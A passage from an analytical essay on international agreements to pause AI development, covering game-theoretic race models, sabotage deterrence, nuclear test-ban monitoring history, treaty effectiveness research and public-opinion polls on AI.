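A's win is safe 85% of the time and catastrophic 15% of the time. If C is the cost of lost control, A should therefore pause when

0.5 ≥ 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

0.15 × C ≥ 0.85 − 0.5 ÷ 0.818 ≈ 0.238

C ≥ 1.59

Losing to a safe rival has a value of 0 here, so restraint requires the step from defeat to catastrophe to be about 1.6 times as bad as the step from victory to defeat. A government that feared extinction only slightly more than domination by a rival would race. By the same method, A should pause while B is racing only if catastrophe has a disutility of at least 8.86.

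These two thresholds separate three of the four worlds that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Preemption, below 1.59, both countries race. In Trust, between 1.59 and 8.86, each country pauses if it expects the other to, as in the trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony, above 8.86, each country pauses whatever the other does.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one country is clearly ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries followed the same policy. Once the cost reaches 1.35, the leader should pause even if its rival races, because it can probably still win. The laggard should keep racing until the cost reaches 3.56, so between those values the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

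A laggard in that position might need an incentive. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes reduce the risks without outside enforcement.

The thresholds move a lot when the assumptions change, as the formulas show for two equal countries:

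| Assumptions | Cost at which a country pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Uncertainty raised to 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

A promise to share the benefits of AI, as in all three drafted plans, would reduce the winner's advantage and so make a pause easier to sustain, if the other side believed it. The first threshold also depends on the assumed risk, and would rise from 1.59 to 2.93 if a government thought that racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%.

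The model also assumes a mild pause, in which a country that pauses can still win the race later, with no risk, and collect the whole prize. MIRI's treaty would stop everyone for possibly decades, so a government deciding whether to sign it would be comparing a race with an outcome in which nobody wins, for which the model has no payoff. The model applies better to a temporary halt that solves the safety problem.

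Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence that more people are worried, but they don't show how any government ranks catastrophe against defeat, on which the threshold depends. A government also gives up very little by signing a declaration.

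Governments can also disagree about the danger, and in this part of the model a single unconvinced government is enough to start a race. Suppose one of two equally capable countries puts the cost at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried country races. The more worried one would have paused with a willing partner, but 3 is far below the threshold of 8.86, so it races as well.

### Why an agreement might expire

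Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, but countries would have to maintain a real pause month after month. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could do so if both were free to leave. The answer depends on breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a country that has agreed to restraint) and on what Gan calls the response window, the time the other country has to respond before the breakout becomes decisive.

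Gan's follower starts six months behind the leader and catches up in two ways. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, in which it picks up knowledge that the leader has already developed, and which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but if the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn. The follower therefore needs longer than six months to draw level. In a simplified version with constant research speed,

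catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the result is 4.9 × 1.59 ÷ 3.9, or about 2, so a six-month lead takes 12 months to erase.

The leader could use those 12 months to pause alone, but some kinds of unilateral restraint are unsafe. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader's government caps the monthly risk from its own companies. If the follower is ignored, the cap cuts the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race and the follower catches up when both have very dangerous systems. Under these assumptions, a sensible domestic rule can increase global risk if the follower's country has no similar rule.

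If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips, so a follower that breaks the pause later can catch up faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. The follower could catch up in 12 months if it broke the pause at the start, in 8.61 months after a year and in 5.74 months after two years, which would leave the leader less than half the original time to react.

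Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a breakout that the other does not answer in time, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so something has to deter cheating. Inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m times per month, and the chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

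2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

This is the deterrence bound. Halving the window doubles the monitoring that the agreement needs. The participation bound comes from the price, which Gan sets at 27m for each country. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 discoveries per month. Both conditions can hold only if

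w ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The pause is worthwhile only while the last column stays above 1.0, the value of an open race. It falls below that at month 18.9, when the window shrinks below 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

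Cooperation would last longer, until month 25.5, if the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a breakout to succeed before the end. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible from the start. Cooperation would end earlier, in month 10.9, if either the leader needed two months to restart its programme or compute doubled every three months instead of every six.

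These dates, including month 18.9, come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The mechanism is more robust than the dates, because the window shrinks in every version Gan tries that has one.

The drafted plans left open whether two evenly matched countries would keep to a deal. Gan's model suggests that they would find it hardest to comply, though they may be the most willing to sign. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months, so the agreement could not begin unless monitoring were cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and a deal would be possible,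 though it would not last as long as one between unequal countries.

Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. The agreement works because countries do not gain from cheating on average, so it could fail if a government miscalculates or likes to gamble.

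The clock runs because the stock of chips grows. An agreement that froze the amount of compute in each country would stop it, but would also limit ordinary uses of AI. Plan A's joint control of new chips might slow the clock, although secret improvements in algorithms would undermine a hardware freeze as they would MIRI's training limits. Gan's price for monitoring also omits the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, which has been a serious obstacle in arms control.

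Gan's results are sensitive to how dangerous AI is. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. In the simulated race the chance is 80%, and with that figure the agreement cannot hold for the first six months, because a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a deadly race, and the rival would know this. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to race to be believable, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

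The effect of a pause is similarly uncertain. A 24-month joint pause reduces the global chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If it cannot, the chance is 79%.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In Gan's game, the only response to cheating is to start racing again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead proposes that states threaten to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

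Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state rushing to build superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be relatively easy, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects such a response has little reason to try. They believe the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way, so deterrence would not depend on a treaty.

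Sabotage addresses a weakness in Gan's model. When a race is very dangerous, a country may not want to answer a breakout by starting a second dangerous project, but it might be willing to stop the first one. Sabotage could also leave the cheater worse off than an open race would, so a smaller chance of discovery might be enough to deter cheating. The saboteur would still have to find the project in time, which would become harder as the number of chips the project needed fell.

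Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a standoff would last. As algorithms and chips improved, a state might eventually no longer need a large data centre, the easiest kind of target. They also worry that if AI projects became very secure against hacking and covert interference, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and a government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. Deterrence also requires every important government to believe in the threat of attack already. A leader who did not take superintelligence seriously would not expect an attack and so would not hold back.

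They do not reject deterrence altogether, because a period of it could give researchers time to improve safety and diplomats time to negotiate, and an uncontrolled race might carry just as much risk of nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly treats a threat of sabotage as a possible default but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable it would be.

States that rely on sabotage instead of an agreement would probably still need much of what a treaty requires. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. Rivals would thus need a shared idea of which projects are intolerable and some way of checking what a data centre is doing, as they would under a treaty. Otherwise, a government could not tell a forbidden project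 from an ordinary one until it had to decide whether to attack.

### Countries as single decision-makers

Most of these models have two players, each a country treated as a single actor with clear goals. Assuming two players is reasonable while the United States and China own most of the world's AI compute, but other countries may become serious competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that more competitors would usually increase the danger. A pause that is stable between two countries could fail when a third has to be deterred as well.

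Treating a country as one player is harder to defend, because private companies build most frontier models. A pause that benefits a country could ruin some of its most valuable firms, and their owners would lobby against it or look for loopholes. A government might therefore comply in good faith while one of its companies cheats, and a foreign inspector might not be able to tell whether the government was involved. Gan models companies in separate papers but does not solve for companies and governments together.

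Repeated dealings could help, because two governments that expect to renew an agreement every year have more to lose by cheating than two that meet once. Gan accepts that leaving out repeated dealings may make cooperation look harder than it is. But leaders change, and Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party in power is also playing a game to keep the presidency every four years. A pause would bring immediate costs in lost investment and slower growth, while its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, which voters would never see.

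## How earlier treaties between rivals were reached and checked

Rival governments have had to bargain over the military secrets that inspectors might learn, a problem that Gan's model leaves out. They bargained over this most thoroughly from 1958 to 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to ban nuclear tests. Leaders on both sides apparently wanted a complete ban, yet the treaty they signed allowed testing underground.

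### What seismographs could detect

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular. In 1954 an American nuclear test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. At first the Soviet Union wanted a ban before any inspections, because it suspected that inspectors would spy. The United States wanted controls first, because it feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could test in secret.

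In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring system could detect. Tests in the air produced sound, radio waves and radioactive debris. Instruments could pick up even small undersea explosions from 10,000 kilometres away, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. A deep underground test released no debris, so the only evidence would be seismic waves, which are easy to confuse with those of an earthquake. The scientists had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

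The scientists hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so every station should record an upward movement first, while in an earthquake some stations should record a downward one. This works only if the signal is well above the background noise, so identifying smaller explosions required more stations. An American study concluded that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events of one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the events left unidentified, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

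In January 1959 the Americans reported that, based on new tests, they now thought the system could reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or larger. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

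Much of this pessimism turned out to be wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Seismologists had found that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do, but they discovered this too late to affect the negotiations.

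They also learned how misleading a threshold can be. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that exceeded a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Magnitude stood in for explosive yield, much as training compute now stands in for what an AI model can do. The two are related by

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

but a and b depend on the rock:

| Formula | a | b | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
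|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate around 1960 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, from later data | 3.92 | 0.81 | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, from later data | 4.45 | 0.75 | 2.5 kilotons |

The same limit would have let the United States test bombs about four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could. A shared limit on training compute could be just as uneven if one country had better algorithms.

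### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators also argued about how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The United States asked for 20 inspections on Soviet territory in 1960 and for 8 to 10 by late 1962. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* says the United States lowered its figure to seven within weeks in early 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the US Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

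Better data justified part of the American retreat. By August 1962, a research programme called VELA suggested that only 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Suppose there were 12 such earthquakes in a year, plus three secret tests that looked the same. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, their chance of catching at least one with three inspections would be

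1 − (12/15 × 11/14 × 10/13) ≈ 52%

With seven inspections, the chance would be about 88%. For a single secret test, the figures would be 23% and 54%.

The difference between three and seven inspections was real, but no seismologist could say whether a 52% chance of getting caught was enough to deter the Soviet Union. That depended on what Soviet leaders would gain from cheating and how much they feared exposure. President Kennedy and his advisers argued about this on 1 August 1962, in a meeting transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001). Kennedy understood that the defense secretary would accept six inspections, although the official position was still 12 to 20. He doubted that the Soviets would risk cheating for the little they could learn from underground tests. John McCloy, a former disarmament adviser, replied that small gains would add up if one side tested for years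 and the other did not. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was more worried that the Soviets would obey the ban while preparing new tests, and then "abrogate massively".

Something similar had just happened in August 1961, when the Soviet Union ended an informal pause in testing and began its largest series yet, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, because that might have looked like preparation. The United States carried out a small underground test about two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April, which makes this a breakout with a slow response in the terms of Gan's model.

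Kennedy also had to consider the Senate. Officials reported at the August meeting that Senator Richard Russell might tolerate fewer inspections but would fight any treaty that gave up international supervision of monitoring stations on Soviet soil. Lowering the number also created a diplomatic problem. In January 1963 a Soviet diplomat argued that the Americans had shown their earlier figure was baseless by halving it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Khrushchev had meanwhile come to believe that an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections in a conversation without an interpreter. The negotiator insisted that the offer was eight to ten.

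In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the figures of three and seven inspections as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. A compromise of five might not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections.

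### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The negotiators then needed only ten days to agree on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could monitor such tests from outside each other's territory, so the treaty has no inspections. It also lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

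Leaving out underground tests suited the armed forces as well. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. Yet governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996, so weak seismology cannot have been the only obstacle. AI negotiators might be tempted to make a similar compromise by limiting very large data centres that satellites can see and leaving out anything that requires inspectors. Developers would then have a reason to move dangerous work into smaller or hidden facilities, much as weapons laboratories moved their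 tests underground.

### Ratification as a separate hurdle

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. Ratification needed two thirds of the votes, and senators voted 48 in favour and 51 against. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes a debate that repeated some of the arguments of 1963. The treaty provided for 321 monitoring stations and on-site inspections. Supporters admitted that very small tests might escape detection but said these would not matter militarily. Opponents also doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them.

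Party politics and timing mattered too. The Republican leadership, confident it had the votes to defeat the treaty, allowed 18 hours of debate on the Senate floor, whereas an earlier missile treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings. In a letter the day before the vote, 62 senators said they would prefer a delay, but a small group blocked it. Kennedy had done more to build support for the 1963 treaty by reassuring the Joint Chiefs and taking several senators to the signing, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

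A president could make a political agreement on AI without the Senate's consent, but the next president could abandon it more easily than a treaty, as happened with the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

### What gave rivals a reason to sign

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and no state could veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, and the plan would have kept it behind the United States during the transition. China might see the same problem in Forethought's plan for an American-led project.

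The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 succeeded because the leading powers' interests had changed. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* notes that an expensive naval race had continued for four years after the First World War. A treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht concludes that it is nearly impossible to reach meaningful agreements before powerful AI exists. Governments' ideas about AI keep changing, so a compromise reached by one set of officials may mean little to the political leaders who take over once the subject becomes important. Leicht recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis.

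The test ban partly supports this advice. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers more willing to compromise, and the treaty they signed the next year was almost identical to a Western draft from two months before the crisis. But that draft came out of four years of apparently fruitless negotiation, which suggests that early work can be useful even when nobody is ready to sign. Waiting for a crisis is also riskier with AI if the first serious accident might be irreversible.

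A treaty can itself create incentives to join. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement. Countries that stayed out therefore lost access to more trade as others joined. Poorer members got more time to comply and later received money to help them. An AI treaty could similarly offer members access to chips. However, chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, while nobody yet has a safe substitute for superintelligence.

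Strong inspection powers may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member has done so. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that such powers go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual patterns of compute use automatically trigger AI inspections, so no government has to make an accusation. The great powers would still have to accept that rule in advance, knowing it could be used against them.

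### Why openness can threaten security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation for many of these failures. An agreement needs enough openness to show that a state is complying, but the same openness may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. No deal is possible if reassuring one side requires more openness than is safe for the other.

The Washington treaty avoided this problem because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could monitor them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how unprepared it was for war.

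In the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to presidential palaces and to the office that handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to help overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspections even though Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and that belief contributed to the war in 2003.

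Coe and Vaynman express the need for openness as a condition. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from successful cheating compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

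Suppose the cheating is a forbidden training run, with S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. If the run has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, then

(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 50 − 1

τ ≥ 0.33

If better algorithms raise the chance of success to 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 88%. The table shows what that could mean for a data-centre inspection. The percentages are invented, but Daley expects inspections to expose most of the secrets in the table.

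| What inspectors examine | Chance of noticing a forbidden run each month | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply, from outside | 20% | Little that satellites do not already show |
| Number of chips and how they are connected | 50% | How quickly the country could mobilise compute, and where its bottlenecks are |
| Records of chip use and network traffic | 80% | Which facilities do military or intelligence work |
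| The training run itself | 95% | How the company builds its best models |

At first, inspectors only need to count chips and examine how they are connected. Once a secret training run is more likely to succeed, they have to examine the training itself. If the host government will only let them see records of chip use, the agreement fails, even though both countries would prefer it to a race.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around a similar problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the idea when officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to tell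 whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones. Thirty Americans lived beside that factory for 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

A data centre would need a comparable method that confirms compliance without exposing the model, and engineers are trying to develop one. Daley warns that records that look harmless now could also reveal more later, because a rival could store them and analyse them with more capable AI. The inspected country might then share less, and the resulting uncertainty would give the treaty's opponents a reason to demand more access. Progress in monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

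### Whether treaties change what states do

Hoffman and colleagues published a broad review of treaty effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They converted the results to a common statistical scale to compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour.

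Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises findings that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. As groups, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Among these treaties, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choices that seemed to help. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

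This suggests that monitoring achieves little unless cheaters face consequences, although a state can hardly punish cheating it has not discovered. The review provides only limited evidence about a deal between the United States and China, because it covers only treaties among more than two countries. That excludes the INF Treaty and the main Cold War limits on long-range missiles. An average for all environmental treaties can also hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol.

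Any such study has to deal with selection. Governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do, so good compliance may not show that a treaty changed anything. In 1962 American strategy was shifting away from very large warheads, which made atmospheric tests less valuable just before the United States agreed to stop them. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance. Selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are, because governments may write them to address the most stubborn problems.

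A more sceptical paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expresses doubt that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If that is right, governments would agree to limit AI only while they considered it unimportant, when they would also see little reason to negotiate. Rivals have sometimes limited important weapons, however. Battleships were central to naval power when they were limited in 1922, and the INF Treaty eliminated missiles that both sides had spent heavily to deploy. But Germany and Japan abandoned naval limits in the 1930s when their politics changed.

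### Where AI differs

Companies that build frontier models must consider customers and investors as well as governments. Inspecting private companies has some precedent, since Soviet inspectors monitored one company's plant in Utah under the INF Treaty. But AI inspectors would be harder to recruit than nuclear or chemical inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors in those two fields at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

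AI also changes much faster than the weapons that earlier treaties covered. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely stayed in place since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change substantially within 6 to 24 months. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI agreement that took as long to prepare would probably regulate obsolete systems, so negotiators would need a way to revise its technical rules without renegotiating the whole agreement.

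The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, so finding the chips proves much less than finding sarin would. The interwar powers never solved the same problem with aircraft factories.

Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles and count those that remained. A government that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors might have another copy elsewhere. Daley therefore argues that monitors would have to detect a forbidden training run while it is under way. The test-ban negotiators did not face that deadline, because inspectors could look for evidence of an explosion afterward.

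## Surveys and role-play exercises

A leader who signed an AI treaty would have to defend it at home, as Kennedy did with the test ban. Pollsters have asked the public how fast AI should develop and who should control it. In the role-play game Intelligence Rising, the designers have watched players act as rival governments and companies.

### An experiment in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In every country, people agreed on average that AI requires regulation, with scores ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China on a scale from 1 to 7.

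The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied at the national or international level. These features were combined at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one mattered by itself.

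Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, or 3 points. Both gaps look smaller than they really are, because the two proposals in a pair matched on any given feature about 43% of the time, and that feature then could not affect the choice. In the other 57% of pairs, the results were roughly

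share choosing safety = 50% + ½ × (12 ÷ 0.57) ≈ 61%

share choosing international rules = 50% + ½ × (3 ÷ 0.57) ≈ 53%

A majority of 53% is slim. Respondents picked whichever proposal appeared first 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered more than whether its rules were international. This suggests that many people have no firm view about the level of regulation, though it does not bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions. The preference for international rules was also nearly 3 points stronger in the last third of the experiment than in the first, a change about as large as the average effect.

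People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents favoured national rules, though a treaty would most need support in those two countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's views often follow their country's competitive position. Support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI at work or in policing, which is mildly encouraging for a treaty that governments would justify on security grounds.

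The survey also asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". People who agreed were more likely to choose international rules for AI. But the question was about global problems in general, and the proposals did not say what a country would have to give up. Someone could support cooperation in principle and still object to a foreign veto over their country's largest training runs.

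### Evidence from China

Chinese respondents supported regulation most strongly, but their preference for safety over innovation was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Their answers on whether AI needs regulation also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 elsewhere. This could reflect a real consensus, or respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster on a subject where the government has a clear position.

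In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, for *Survey*. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. But according to a longer account of *Survey*, 60.7% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while about 26% thought it would be safe regardless of how much the two countries cooperated. Optimism about AI therefore does not rule out support for an agreement with a rival. These students may one day have more influence on policy than most of their generation, but they answered more than two years ago, and the question did not specify what cooperation would involve.

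### How fast Americans want AI to develop

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample. It would be about 5 points for Republicans alone if they made up about a third of respondents, so it is not certain that most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly.

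About eight in ten of the same respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump has nevertheless resisted slowing AI down out of concern that China would gain an advantage.

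Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 38% were very concerned, and the other 35% were somewhat concerned. When asked to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of those who worry about AI might therefore prefer rules against misuse to a treaty that halts development.

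Quinnipiac also offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. About 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar preference for slowing AI without stopping it. Quinnipiac's question was about American companies, so respondents who wanted a slowdown might have assumed that China would slow down too, or might not have considered China.

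### What happens when slowing down has a price

Other pollsters asked people to weigh caution against competing concerns. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) describes a question that contrasted careful development with rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, covers several versions of the choice between rules and bans.

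| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead | About 80% to 20% |
| Goddard | Whether slowing down is acceptable if the country might fall behind | Split |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, or an outright ban | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Banning a local data centre that would have no AI-specific rules | 57% for the ban |
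| AI Policy Institute | Banning the same data centre when it would have mandatory safeguards | 38% for the ban |

The first two polls asked different questions, which is why their results look contradictory. The Fox News poll also described the careful option as a way to manage risks to the United States, so a patriotic voter could choose it comfortably. The Politico poll asked people to accept that caution might make their country lose its lead. Respondents were split, although 63% had said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

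The Politico question concerned a slowdown that lets China catch up. An agreement with China is supposed to prevent that, because both countries would slow down. Someone who rejects a unilateral slowdown might accept one that binds both countries, as in the trust dilemma, so the Politico result may understate support for a joint agreement.

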